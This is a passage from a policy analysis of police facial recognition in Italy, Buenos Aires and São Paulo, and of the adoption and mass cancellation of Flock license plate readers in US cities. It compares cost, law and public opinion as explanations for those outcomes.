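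| Buenos Aires | Live search for fugitives | City judge, April 2022 | Missing safeguards and oversight | At least until the end of 2023 |
| São Paulo | The tender | City audit court, December 2022, and a judge, May 2023 | Discriminatory search terms, then privacy and racial bias | About four months, then a few days |

None of these decisions was based on price. The authorities in all four places obeyed them, but police do not always obey such decisions. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Moscow police had violated a man's privacy by using facial recognition to trace and arrest him in the metro. The police kept using the technology in the metro, according to *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025).

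### Como buys cameras it cannot switch on

In 2016 hundreds of migrants camped in the park beside Como's railway station after Swiss border guards turned them back. The crisis was over in three months, but the head of the municipal police later wrote that it had spread "a sense of insecurity". The provincial police chief, however, told reporters that the province was one of the safest in Italy and that the station area had no particular crime problem.

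Privacy International's *How facial recognition is spreading in Italy* describes Como's purchase of facial recognition, using documents that three researchers got through freedom of information requests. Huawei approached the city in September 2018 and presented its products. The city then put out a tender for a system much like the one Huawei had presented. A2A Smart City, part of an Italian energy group, was the only bidder and won. It installed six cameras with Huawei software around a park. The system could recognize faces, detect loitering and abandoned packages, search for anyone on a blacklist, and omit VIPs on a "red list" from recordings. This looks like the vendor-led buying described by the garbage can model.

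Como assessed the privacy risks only after awarding the contract. A2A told officials in January 2019 that it was contacting the data protection authority, but the authority seems to have learned of the system from the researchers. On February 26, 2020, the authority ruled that the processing was illegal and ordered the city to suspend it.

The ruling rested on a 2018 decree that lets police process biometric data only if this is strictly necessary and a law or regulation specifically provides for it. Como had cited a 2009 law that lets municipalities put video cameras in public places. According to Portolano Cavallo's *Facial Recognition*, the authority held that the 2009 law was not enough, because the system went beyond ordinary video surveillance and no rule yet covered face recognition. Como could not fix this by rewriting a policy, since a city cannot pass a national law.

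Como had meanwhile sought more cameras. Espansione TV's *Sicurezza dei giardini a lago* (2019) describes a €261,000 tender to replace 32 camera installations and add new ones, three of them with face recognition. The city installed the face recognition cameras in May 2020, three months after the order, and kept them, turned off, in case the law changed. That August, local newspapers reported that the system had failed the city's tests because the cameras did not recognize faces. A procurement database would list Como as a buyer twice, although the city never had a system that was both lawful and working.

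In 2023 Como sought bids for 99 cameras that read license plates, in a contract worth over €770,000, nearly three times the 2019 tender (Espansione TV, *Nuove telecamere per controllare Como*, 2023). By November 2024 the city had 95 of them running at 40 entry points. In one 12-hour period they logged 188,000 passages by almost 73,000 vehicles, including 490 without insurance, according to Espansione TV's *Lettura targhe a Como* (2024). Plate readers are not a direct substitute for facial recognition, but the purchase shows that Como had money for cameras and went on buying automated surveillance where the law let it.

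### From a local order to a national moratorium

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, objected to some police uses of facial recognition but not others. In July 2018 it found nothing unlawful in SARI Enterprise, the Interior Ministry's tool for searching a mug shot database with a still image. RPLT, an Italian law firm, contrasts that decision with the one on Como. The Garante rejected the ministry's planned live version, a mobile system that would compare passers-by with a watchlist of up to 10,000 faces, because it lacked a legal basis (Garante privacy, 2021).

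On December 1, 2021, Parliament turned the authority's position into a general rule by suspending video surveillance with facial recognition in places open to the public. The suspension would last until Parliament passed a law on the subject, or until the end of 2023 at the latest. EDRi's *Italy introduces a moratorium on video surveillance systems that use facial recognition* calls it the first such law in an EU country to bind private companies. Supermarkets and cinemas could not install the technology. Police could, but only with a favorable opinion from the data protection authority, which courts and prosecutors did not need.

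Legislators have since extended the moratorium twice, first to the end of 2025 and then to the end of 2027. Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a coalition of Italian rights groups that campaigned for the second extension, reported in March 2026 that parliament had given it final approval in the preceding weeks, so the vote came after the previous extension had expired. California's body camera moratorium expired in similar circumstances, but Italy's was renewed because a member of a small opposition party amended the yearly bill that postpones expiring deadlines.

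Politicians on both sides have described the moratorium as stricter than it is. In November 2022 the authority asked the southern city of Lecce for the purpose and legal basis of a planned system and the databases it would use. Inquirer Technology's headline, *Italy outlaws facial recognition tech, except to fight crime*, made this sound like a new ban, though the moratorium was almost a year old. When Interior Minister Matteo Piantedosi called in 2023 for facial recognition in Rome, Milan and Naples, the opposition politician Filippo Sensi replied that the moratorium prohibited it (Biometric Update's *Italy considers new biometric surveillance pilots amidst opposition's concerns*). The moratorium allowed police use that the authority had approved.

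The Interior Ministry was already using a system without that approval. Rijtano (2026), in *Privacy watchdog halted facial recognition at Rome's Olympic Stadium*, found that from 2021 to 2025, whenever the system was on, cameras at the gates took seven photographs of each person who entered. The operators stored the photographs for seven days with the name, birth date and seat on each person's ticket. After a crime, an operator could upload a suspect's image and search the whole crowd's photographs for a match. The system cost about €149,000 to install and upgrade.

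The data protection authority first inspected the stadium in August 2024, three years after the installation. In March 2025 Piantedosi assured the Senate that the technology complied with privacy rules. On May 28 the authority sent the ministry an email marked "extremely urgent" asking it to suspend the system, and the ministry did so the next day. The ministry refused to say how many people the system had identified. The moratorium may have discouraged other cities from buying the technology, but the stadium's system stayed in use until inspectors and journalists looked into it.

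### What the EU allows police to do live

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2024, has forbidden police to use live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

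These exceptions apply only in a country that has passed its own law to use them. A country may adopt all three, some or none, and may set stricter terms. Its law must require a judge or an independent authority to approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start first, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours. If refused, they must stop and delete the data. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand.

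Live facial recognition by police in an EU country therefore stays illegal if parliament does nothing, whereas a moratorium would expire. To predict when police there will start scanning crowds, a forecaster should watch the national legislature, since a lower price cannot make the scanning legal.

The act, by contrast, treats retrospective search as high-risk, so police may use it if they meet certain duties, which an EU law called the Digital Omnibus has postponed until December 2027, according to Padella (2026), in *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia*. Tracol, drawing on a 2021 report, lists 16 member states whose police already searched recorded footage and four more that expected to. Austria's police had used their software 581 times and identified 83 suspects, one for every seven uses.

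Few countries have taken up the AI Act's exceptions for live facial recognition. Italy did so in September 2026, and Sweden's government has prepared a law. Hungary changed its rules in March 2025 so that police could use facial recognition for minor offenses, including attending a banned Pride march. Digital rights groups argued that this violated the AI Act, so Hungary is a poor example of using the exceptions as intended.

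### Italy's decree of 2026

NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) covers Italy's Legislative Decree 160 of September 9, 2026, which applies from September 30. The government's first draft would have let police turn the faces of everyone at a match, concert or demonstration into biometric templates and keep them for seven days. In July the data protection authority objected that this did not comply with the AI Act. The government approved an amended version on August 4. According to news agency reports that Rijtano cites, it still lets police photograph everyone who enters and keep the pictures for seven days, but they may create templates only after a crime.

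Article 8 of the approved text covers live facial recognition to prevent specific threats and to find missing people and victims. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* sets out the procedure. A public prosecutor decides on requests from a provincial police chief, a provincial commander of the Carabinieri or the Guardia di Finanza (both national forces), or the head of a central police service. The authorization must name the area and the people sought. It lasts up to 15 days, and the prosecutor can extend it by another 15. Police must build a database for each purpose, and they delete it when the authorization ends, according to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026).

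Critics objected to prosecutors granting this kind of permission, because prosecutors represent one side in a criminal case and a judge grants it in other parts of Italian criminal procedure. The decree also requires police to delete data from an unauthorized use unless they obtained it lawfully "on another legal basis", and critics objected that it does not say what that basis could be. The data protection authority had warned about this clause in July, but the government kept it.

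The decree resolves the question that stopped Como in 2020, but neither mayors nor municipal police commanders are among the officials who may request live recognition. Como's dormant cameras could scan the park only if a national police force asked a prosecutor. The moratorium presumably still applies to shops and cinemas, since it runs to the end of 2027 and the decree covers police work.

### Buenos Aires and the wrong Guillermo Ibarrola

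Buenos Aires scanned crowds and arrested people before a court intervened. In April 2019 the city's security ministry launched a live facial recognition system to find fugitives, the Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos. The ministry bought the software from an Argentine company, Danaide, without a competitive tender, and ran it on up to 300 cameras the city already owned. The city credited the system with roughly 1,700 arrests.

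The watchlist came from CONARC, a national register of people wanted by the courts, which held some 40,000 names and no photographs. The ministry used each person's identity number to fetch a picture from the national identity registry. If a clerk had typed the wrong number, the system loaded an innocent person's photograph and correctly matched it to that person. In July 2019 police arrested Guillermo Ibarrola at a train station over a robbery in a city hundreds of miles away and held him for six days. The suspect was another man with the same name, but the register listed Ibarrola's identity number, so better face matching could not have prevented the arrest.

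Human Rights Watch reported in 2020 that the register had listed at least 166 children over three years, some with obviously wrong ages. Officials later acknowledged that at least 140 mistakes in the data had led to police checks or arrests. There were about 1,700 arrests in all, or roughly 12 for every mistake, although some of the mistakes led only to a check of papers.

Buenos Aires paused its facial recognition system in March 2020, when people began wearing masks in the pandemic, and that October the city legislature added the system to the public security law. A digital rights group, the Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino, sued, and the human rights organization CELS joined the case. In April 2022 Judge Roberto Andrés Gallardo suspended the system as a precaution. He had found that the security ministry had requested data from the identity registry millions of times, far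 more than a list of 40,000 fugitives could explain, and that the searches included well-known politicians. The city denied spying and said it had other lawful reasons to consult the registry.

Another judge, Elena Liberatori, took over the case and ruled in September 2022 that the city had put the system into operation unconstitutionally. City law called for a special commission of the legislature to monitor video surveillance and gave the ombudsman a role in auditing it, but the city had started scanning without either check working. An appeals court upheld the ruling in April 2023. It said the city could restart the system once the oversight bodies were working and someone had investigated whether the software treated people differently according to their personal characteristics.

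Unlike Como, Buenos Aires could meet its conditions without help from the national government. It only needed the legislature to appoint its commission and the ministry to allow an inquiry into bias. Yet the system was off at the end of 2023, 20 months after Gallardo's order. The city was still appealing, so officials may have preferred to win the appeal rather than accept outside scrutiny. Cost is unlikely to explain the delay, since the city owned the cameras and had already bought the software.

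### São Paulo's stopped and restarted tender

In 2022 São Paulo announced Smart Sampa, a much larger system that was to connect 20,000 cameras to one control center by 2024, with software that could search for faces, missing people and stolen vehicles. The first tender document also asked for cameras that could track a "suspicious" person by features such as color, and flag "vadiagem" (roughly, vagrancy), an old offense in Brazilian law. Civil rights groups objected that this would automate racial profiling.

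In December 2022 the city's audit court, which reviews municipal contracts, suspended the tender. The city removed the disputed words, and the auditors let the tender continue in April 2023. On May 18, in a case brought by left-wing city councilors, a judge suspended it again, citing the risk of racial discrimination and the lack of legal protection for the data. Brazil's 2018 data protection law leaves public security to a separate statute, which Congress had not passed. An appeals judge lifted the suspension within a week.

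In São Paulo, as in Como, police had no specific law to rely on. Italian law forbade biometric policing until a statute allowed it, while the Brazilian appeals judge let the city buy its system before a statute was passed. Cost and accuracy do not explain the difference.

São Paulo signed a contract in August 2023 for R$9.8 million a month, or about R$118 million a year, which was about 0.1 percent of the city's budget. The monthly cost was R$490 for each of the planned 20,000 cameras, close to $100 at the time. The city could easily afford this, but so could many cities that have no similar system.

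The network had 50,000 cameras by October 2026, according to Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Smart Sampa já mandou 3.629 foragidos de volta à prisão* (2026). That total probably includes private cameras that residents and businesses have connected. The city reports arresting 3,629 fugitives, who were sent back to prison, and 6,850 people caught in the act. Only the fugitive arrests are much evidence about facial recognition, because an operator watching ordinary video can spot a robbery in progress. The city also uses the arrest totals as publicity, displaying them on a counter on the program's website called the "Prisômetro", or prison meter.

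By the middle of 2025, the system had caught somewhat more than 1,000 fugitives, and police had taken at least 23 people to a station because of wrong matches, or about one mistaken detention for every 50 arrests. At that rate, there would have been about 70 or 80 mistaken detentions by October 2026, though the software or the procedures may have improved. The count leaves out people whom the cameras recognized correctly but whose warrants a court had already canceled, the same kind of failure that put Ibarrola in a cell.

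*Smart Sampa samba em seus erros* (Miguel, 2026) calls São Paulo's Smart Sampa system a "black box" and argues that nobody can tell whether it reproduces racist policing. The city has published two transparency reports, so the system is not completely opaque, but arrest totals cannot show whether it does without data on the race of everyone the software flagged. In November 2026, *Vazamentos do Smart Sampa expõem riscos da vigilância em SP* (Bolina, 2026) reported two data leaks from the system.

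São Paulo has kept expanding Smart Sampa despite the errors and leaks. In June 2026 the city presented a helicopter that will feed the system images from a camera billed as able to recognize faces 40 kilometers away (Farias, 2026, *Prefeitura de SP lança helicóptero com câmera para reconhecimento facial*). Resolving a face from that distance would take a lens several meters wide, so 40 kilometers is more likely the distance at which the camera can make out large objects. The city has also moved the control center into the historic post office building, where it will share space with state government services, according to Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Prefeitura inaugura Central de Inteligência da cidade*.

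### São Paulo among other Brazilian cities

O Panóptico, a project of the Rio de Janeiro research center CESeC, tracks police facial recognition across Brazil. In April 2025 it counted 376 active projects in places with nearly 83 million residents, about 40 percent of the population. São Paulo's 11.5 million people make up about a seventh of those residents. The 83 million overstates how many people walk past a camera with face matching, because it includes everyone in a place with a project, and a small town's project may consist of a few cameras on the main road.

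São Paulo was also late to adopt facial recognition. The state of Bahia began using live recognition in its capital, Salvador, at the end of 2018 and made its first arrest with it during the 2019 carnival. Rio's police tried it in 2019. At four matches in the Maracanã stadium, they stopped 11 people because of alerts, and seven of the alerts were wrong. Rio's trial did not immediately become permanent, but Bahia's system kept growing and later spread to dozens of other cities in the state.

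The best-known Brazilian figure on race comes from the same group of researchers, who followed 151 arrests in four states in 2019. They could establish race in only 42 cases, and 38 of those people, or 90.5 percent, were Black. About half of the 151 arrests were in Bahia, where roughly 80 percent of residents are Black or of mixed race, compared with about 56 percent nationally. Part of the imbalance therefore reflects where police first used the cameras. Courts also issue warrants disproportionately against Black Brazilians, so a system that matches faces to warrants would repeat that pattern even if it never made a mistake.

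Money mattered more in small towns than in São Paulo. In October 2019 Brazil's Justice Ministry allowed states and cities to spend national public security funds on cameras with facial recognition. Members of Congress can also direct part of the federal budget to projects in their home states, and in Goiás, in central Brazil, one deputy directed such money to facial recognition in dozens of municipalities. Goiás soon had more projects than any other state. Many of these towns had little crime and probably would not have paid for the systems themselves. The threshold model fits them well because the systems cost the towns almost nothing and no court or regulator blocked them.

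## License plate cameras in American cities: fast adoption, then cancellation

American police adopted license plate readers much as small towns in Goiás adopted facial recognition, often with state or federal money and without a council vote. The readers became far more common in the United States than facial recognition, but hundreds of cities and counties canceled them in 2025 and 2026.

### How the cameras and the shared network work

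A license plate reader is a roadside camera that photographs passing cars, usually from behind. Software converts the plate number to text and stores it with the time and place. The system can immediately check the number against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles and alert officers, much like live facial recognition. Officers can also search the stored records to see where a car has been.

Reading a plate is easier than matching a face, but the software can misread a character and the list of wanted vehicles can be out of date. A Los Angeles inspector general reported that in two months the city's police investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles the system had wrongly flagged as stolen (Smalley 2026, *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*).

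The system in Los Angeles came from Flock Safety, an Atlanta company. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026), an NPR report, describes how it works. Flock's software records a car's make, model and color as well as its plate, so police can look for a car without knowing the plate number. Agencies that share their data can search one another's records, and a national lookup lets officers trace a car far outside their own city. The system logs which agency ran each search and the reason the officer gave.

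A license plate search finds more cars as more towns join the network, while a mug shot search works equally well whether or not the next town has one. In the threshold model, each agency's benefit would therefore rise with the number of adopters, which speeds up adoption while the network grows and can speed up cancellation once it shrinks.

### What a camera costs and who approves it

Tempe, Arizona, had a Flock contract worth $80,000 (Gioino, 2026, *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*) and 33 cameras (Centers, 2026, *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*). If the $80,000 paid for one year, each camera cost about $2,400 a year. A city with eight cameras, such as Santa Cruz, California, would pay about $19,000 a year at that rate, much less than one police officer's salary.

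A contract of that size can be small enough for city staff to sign on their own, which lets police avoid a council vote. Police also avoid votes by using outside money. The Texas Tribune found that a Texas state agency had quietly spent $30 million from a tax on car insurance on Flock cameras. Many places also did not require surveillance purchases to appear on a public agenda. The village of Scarsdale, New York, canceled its contract in August 2025, after more than 450 residents had signed a petition against it. One of the organizers, Mayra Kirkendall-Rodriguez, argued that such purchases should always go on municipal agendas (King, 2025).

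### Adoption before and after Flock

*The rapid diffusion of license plate readers in US law enforcement agencies* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of a representative national sample of agencies with 100 or more officers. At least two-thirds used plate readers, more than three times as many as ten years before. The average agency had about eight readers, more than double the earlier number.

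If the share more than tripled to two-thirds, it started at no more than about 22 percent. In the threshold model with the invented spread of s = 1.5, the cost would have to fall by about 83 percent to produce that increase. Lum and colleagues did not point to such a price drop. They thought federal and state funding, advocacy by police leaders and the intuitive appeal of the readers had probably contributed. A grant has the same effect as a price cut for the agency that receives it, while advocacy fits the contagion and learning models, so the survey can't separate these explanations. Agencies also rarely tracked how they used the readers, and little strong research showed that the readers prevented crime, so few departments can have measured the benefit before buying them.

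Flock had contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies by February 2026, more than a quarter of those in the country. In August 2026 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, said the company's network had more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states and scanned over 20 billion vehicles a month. Private customers own some of the cameras, so agencies average fewer than about 24 each.

License plate cameras cost thousands of dollars a year, yet they spread further than Clearview's free app, which had reached at most about a tenth of agencies. This can still fit the threshold model, because every town has car thefts that a plate reader can help with, whereas few small departments often have a clear photograph of an unknown suspect. Flock says its cameras helped close roughly a million investigations and find about 10,000 missing people in a year, but the company is the only source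 for those figures.

### Searches for immigration enforcement

Flock says each customer decides who can see its data. But many city officials discovered that they had shared records more widely than they knew, and that federal agencies, including the Border Patrol, had searched those records. In August 2025 the company admitted to a pilot program with Customs and Border Protection, although its chief executive, Garrett Langley, had earlier denied having federal contracts. It had also run one with Homeland Security Investigations. Langley announced on August 25 that Flock had paused both, according to SlashGear's *Cities Are Fighting Back Against The Law-Breaking Flock License Plate Cameras*.

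After the pilots ended, local officers could still run searches for federal agents. Researchers, journalists and city officials found searches in the logs with "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement) or "immigration" as the stated reason. Flock responded by adding filters that block such words where state law forbids the search, and later added a menu of offense types. Susie O'Hara, a Santa Cruz councilor, objected that an officer could choose a more acceptable offense.

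In California the sharing could also break the law, because the state forbids cities to give plate data to federal or out-of-state agencies. According to a City of Berkeley (2026) police oversight paper, police in Mountain View found early in 2026 that Flock had turned on nationwide access to their data without telling them. The setting gave access to federal agencies, including the Air Force. Fortune (2026) reported that Flock told Santa Cruz it had since turned off the national search tool for all California agencies.

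Austin, Texas, was among the first large cities to leave Flock, letting its pilot expire on July 1, 2025. *Procurement Power* (Hamid, 2025) attributes this to residents' rejection of a network used for immigration enforcement. Neighboring San Marcos and Hays County turned Flock down because officials had asked for evidence that the cameras worked and received none. In October, Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Eugene, Oregon, shut off their cameras. According to Young Americans for Liberty, a libertarian campaign group, Flock technicians then installed two new cameras in Cambridge without the city's knowledge. The city called this a material breach and terminated the contract.

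Flagstaff, Arizona, first tried to keep the cameras under stricter rules. Its police stopped taking part in the national and statewide lookups, shared data with only two local agencies, and cut the storage period from 30 days to 14. Residents still opposed them, and the council voted to end the contract for all 36 cameras. Mayor Becky Daggett had hoped that safeguards would be enough, but concluded that the community no longer trusted Flock.

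On January 13, 2026, six days after an ICE agent killed Renee Macklin Good in Minneapolis, the Santa Cruz council voted to leave. O'Hara said the killing had strengthened her view that the city should not take part in the system. At least 30 localities canceled or switched off their cameras between the start of 2025 and February 2026, many of them in the last three months of that period.

### Officer misuse and the Republican states

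Cancellations rose much faster in August 2026, when The Washington Post reported that more than 50 officers had faced accusations, charges or convictions for misusing plate readers. Some had tracked former partners. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted an officer on 100 felony counts.

On August 26 Tempe, which leans Democratic, turned off its cameras. Three hours later the Republican-leaning town of Cave Creek did the same. Tempe's own monthly audits had found no misuse, and its mayor, Corey Woods, agreed that the cameras had helped police, but he thought the risk of misuse was too great. Cave Creek's officials objected that they couldn't protect residents' data once outside agencies had searched it. The threshold model predicts that a city will keep a cheap system it finds useful, so Tempe is a clear counterexample unless the model includes the risk of misuse.

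Two Republican governors then acted against the cameras within days of each other. Greg Abbott of Texas barred state agencies from paying for Flock cameras on August 28, just before The Texas Tribune published its report on the insurance tax. Ron DeSantis of Florida criticized the cameras as an invasion of privacy, and on August 31 the state's transportation department barred plate readers from state highways. Several Florida sheriffs went further and stopped using Flock entirely.

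Abbott's order affected towns partly through their budgets. Hewitt, Texas, ended its program because it had lost state funding, and Stephens County canceled cameras it had not yet installed. A list of reasons for cancellation would put both under cost, although a political decision had changed the cost.

Flock responded to the misuse cases by cutting its default storage period from 30 days to seven and requiring a case code for searches. The ACLU warned that an exception called "evidence mode" might let police keep data from searches indefinitely, Common Dreams reported.

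### San Diego, New Bedford and Providence vote

San Diego has adopted and rejected streetlight cameras twice in about ten years. A decade ago, the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, then ended the program after public opposition, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a reprint from The San Diego Union-Tribune. The city later installed smart streetlights again. On November 16, 2026, its council voted 7–0 to remove them and end the city's Flock contract, according to Hindmon and Rusch (2026), in *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*.

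The San Diego City Council left the cameras in place when it considered rules for police surveillance tools in December 2025. *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that a majority opposed the contract once Councilmember Stephen Whitburn came out against it on October 13, 2026. *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (NBC 7 San Diego, 2026) reports that several members switched at around the time the city learned that a police officer might have used the cameras to track a victim of domestic violence. Neither the price nor the software had changed enough since December to explain the unanimous vote to end the contract.

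In New Bedford, Massachusetts, a temporary shutdown of Flock license plate cameras became a ban within about two months. The cameras had been off since August, and in September the city council passed a temporary ordinance to keep them off. Councilor Shane Burgo told Lennon (2026), in *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown*, that the aim was regulation, not a permanent ban. The council later passed a ban anyway. Mayor Jon Mitchell offered restrictions instead and vetoed it, but the council overrode the veto 8 to 3 in November (The Providence Focal, *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras*, 2026). The contract had already expired, so the ban mainly stops a later mayor or police chief from signing a new one.

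On December 3, the city council in Providence, Rhode Island, gave final approval to an ordinance that bans plate readers from any company on city property, according to The Providence Focal's *Providence City Council Bans Flock Cameras* (2026). The city has 60 Flock cameras. Mayor Brett Smiley promised a veto, and the outcome was still undecided in early December. The ordinance passed 9 to 3, one vote short of the 10 needed for an override, News Radio 920 AM's *Mayor Promises Veto Of Council Ban Of Automated Reading Cameras* (2026) reported.

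### Councils take over the approval of new technology

Some governments have also changed who approves future purchases. In August 2026 the council in Urbana, Illinois, passed an ordinance that requires council approval for new police technology and databases, according to WAND-TV's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*. The database requirement matters because a police department can join a shared search network without buying a camera.

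Los Angeles's police commission voted in July to require public input and its own approval for new plate reader contracts. El Paso's council unanimously shut down a 150-camera system in September and barred city officials from installing cameras again without its consent. Austin's council told the city manager early in 2026 to draft an ordinance on surveillance technology. The proposal behind it would require police to publish use policies at least two weeks before a vote, according to Stateside Associates' *The Regulatory Shift in Municipal Surveillance*.

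These rules resemble Somerville's, but requiring a council's approval doesn't mean the council will refuse. San Diego's councilors had a chance to restrict the cameras 11 months before they voted to remove them.

### How many governments have canceled

Groups that count cancellations report different totals because they count different things. Common Dreams used figures from the campaign Ban Flock Cameras, while TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) used those of Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* also includes suspensions. The Institute for Justice (2026), a nonprofit law firm that is suing over plate readers in Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose, California, keeps the most recent list.

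| Source | Count | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Public | At least 30 | January 2025 to February 2026 | Flock contracts canceled or cameras switched off |
| Common Dreams | 82 | August 2021 to May 2026 | Flock contracts terminated |
| Gioino | Over 90 | To August 26, 2026 | Cities that moved to cancel or reject Flock, from DeFlock, an activist project that maps plate readers |
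| TechSpot | 214 | 2021 to late August 2026 | Flock terminations, suspensions and nonrenewals |
| Institute for Justice | 284 | January 2025 to October 22, 2026 | Canceled contracts with any vendor, without pauses or changes of vendor |

The count of 284 is the best available because it leaves out temporary pauses and each entry has a date and a source. Most also have a reason. The count is approximate because Newburgh, New York, appears twice and a few entries are for cameras that were never installed. It also stops before San Diego's vote.

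The 284 cancellations are between 5 and 6 percent of the more than 5,000 agencies under contract with Flock. Secure Justice recorded 90 cancellations in August, four times as many as in July and about 1.8 percent of Flock's customers. If that monthly rate lasted a year, about a fifth of customers would leave. The rate may have fallen since, as the Institute for Justice lists 30 cancellations for the first 22 days of October, though late reports could raise that number.

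Flock said at the end of August that new city partnerships in 2026 had outpaced nonrenewals by about 10 to one, but did not give the number of new customers. Secure Justice had counted 165 cancellations in 2026 by then, so a ratio of 10 to one would mean roughly 1,650 new customers in eight months. The company reported more than 5,000 agencies in February and more than 5,000 communities in August, figures too imprecise to confirm or rule out growth on that scale. The ratio would also be higher if "nonrenewals" excludes contracts that cities ended early. Of the 89 most recent entries in the Institute for Justice's database, from September and October 2026, 61 are early terminations. Flock was probably still gaining customers in August, but it is unclear how many, and cancellations were heaviest at the end of the period its figure covers.

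Cancellations can also cause more cancellations. In October 2026 the mayor of Richmond, Virginia, announced that the city would not renew its contract because the tool had become "less useful" now that other local governments had left. Brian Hofer, who now runs Secure Justice, also expects departures to weaken the network.

### Comparison with the facial recognition bans

Plate reader cancellations spread much faster than facial recognition bans. Local governments passed nearly one facial recognition ban a month at the peak in 2019 and 2020, compared with about three plate reader cancellations a day in August 2026. Part of the gap exists because a ban needs an ordinance, while a police chief can end a contract with a letter. In 22 of the 89 recent entries, police chiefs, sheriffs or their departments made the decision themselves, sometimes after weeks of complaints from residents. There were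 also far more plate reader contracts to cancel than there were cities whose police ran their own face searches.

Both backlashes followed revelations about what police were doing. New Orleans banned facial recognition after residents learned that detectives had been using it, and Santa Cruz left Flock after learning where the city's data had gone. The two backlashes differ more in the role of national events. The killing of George Floyd helped pass the Minneapolis ban, but nine places had already acted. Immigration enforcement was a major cause of the early plate reader cancellations, yet only one of the 89 recent entries mentions federal agents. Most cite privacy, public trust or residents' complaints. These short entries can leave out a motive, but by the fall of 2026 opposition to plate readers had clearly spread beyond immigration.

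Money comes up in about nine of the 89 entries, including those for the Texas towns that lost state funds. Itasca County, Minnesota, called its cameras "easy money to cut". This small minority of places fits the threshold model, since the benefit was low or the price to them rose.

The plate reader cancellations differed most from the facial recognition bans in their party politics. Thirteen of the 22 local bans were in Massachusetts or California, and most of the cities that passed them vote heavily Democratic. The cancellations started in similar places, including Cambridge and Santa Cruz, which had banned facial recognition by the end of 2020. But Massachusetts and California account for only nine of the 89 recent entries, while Texas and Wisconsin have 12 each. In Hood County, Texas, a constable covered the cameras after county commissioners voted to remove them, arguing that warrantless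 tracking had no place in a free society, according to The Signal's *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (2026). In Congress, Hawley opened an investigation of Flock on the same day that Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, promised a bill against it.

Plate readers photograph nearly everyone who drives, which may explain the wider opposition. Drivers pass the cameras every day, while most residents of a city with retrospective face search never learn whether police searched for them. The surge also came in the months before the November 2026 elections, when officials had more reason to respond to complaints, but the misuse cases came at the same time.

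Cancellations may prove less durable than the facial recognition bans, of which 21 of 22 appear to survive. A city that has only canceled a contract can sign another without repealing anything. Tempe said it would not hire a replacement vendor, and Englewood, Colorado, rejected cameras from Axon when it dropped Flock's. But Denver was looking at other vendors in early 2026, and Los Angeles police were still negotiating with Flock in September. Residents of a city without cameras can also appear in the network. For example, the city of Newburgh left Flock, but the neighboring town of Newburgh kept its cameras.

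## How well cost, politics and law each explain the cases

The plate reader cancellations complete the 16 episodes used to test the six explanations of why governments adopt or abandon a technology: falling cost (the threshold model), contagion, copying between governments, elections and public opinion, veto points and state law, and vendor-led buying. The table shortens these to cost, contagion, copying, opinion, law and vendors. Its last column lists the explanations whose predictions fit what happened, though in several rows the fit is a matter of judgment.

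| Episode | Price to the buyer | Trigger | Who could block it | Outcome | Duration | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview trials, United States | Fell to zero | Free offer to officers | Nobody, until departments found out | Users at up to 1,803 agencies, mostly on trials | Under a year at full scale | Contagion, vendors |
| 21 local bans still in force | Low for most cities | Campaigns, revelations, protests | Councils | Ban | From 44 months to over seven years so far | Opinion, copying |
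| New Orleans | Free searches throughout | Revelation of use, then murders and new councilors | Council | Ban, then use under conditions | 19 months | Opinion |
| Virginia | No known change | Vendors' lobbying | Legislature | Rules replaced the ban | 12 months | Law, opinion |
| California body cameras | No known change | End date in the law | Legislature | Limit expired | 36 months | Law |
| Milwaukee | Free licenses | Residents' testimony | Police chief, under pressure from the council and an oversight board | Moratorium | Since February 2026 | Opinion |
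| Chinese prefectures | Any change was national | Local unrest | No outside body | More contracts | Within a quarter | Cost (higher benefit) |
| South Wales | National funding | Lawsuit | Court of Appeal | New rules, then renewed use | Length of pause unclear | Law |
| London | Fixed cameras need fewer staff | New police policy | High Court | Expansion | No halt during the lawsuit | Cost, law |
| Como | City could afford it | Vendor's pitch | Data protection authority | Cameras off | Since February 2020 | Vendors, law |
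| Rome's Olympic Stadium | Already paid | Inspection | Data protection authority | System off | Since May 2025 | Law |
| Buenos Aires | Already paid | Lawsuit | City judges | System off | At least 20 months | Law |
| São Paulo | About 0.1% of the city budget | Complaints of racial profiling | Audit court, then a judge | Delay, then 50,000 cameras | Four months, then days | Law, briefly |
| Towns in Goiás | Federal money | Grants | Nobody | Adoption | – | Cost |
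| Spread of plate readers, United States | Grants to many agencies | Grants, police advocacy | Often nobody | Over 5,000 agencies with Flock alone | Since the 2000s | Cost, contagion |
| Plate reader cancellations | Steady for most | Immigration searches, officers' misuse | Councils, police chiefs, governors | 284 cancellations | January 2025 to October 2026 | Opinion |

Cost could explain four episodes, and in all four a government was starting to use a system or buying more of it. When governments stopped, the price had usually stayed the same, and in Milwaukee it was zero. The exceptions are a few towns that gave up plate readers after losing state money.

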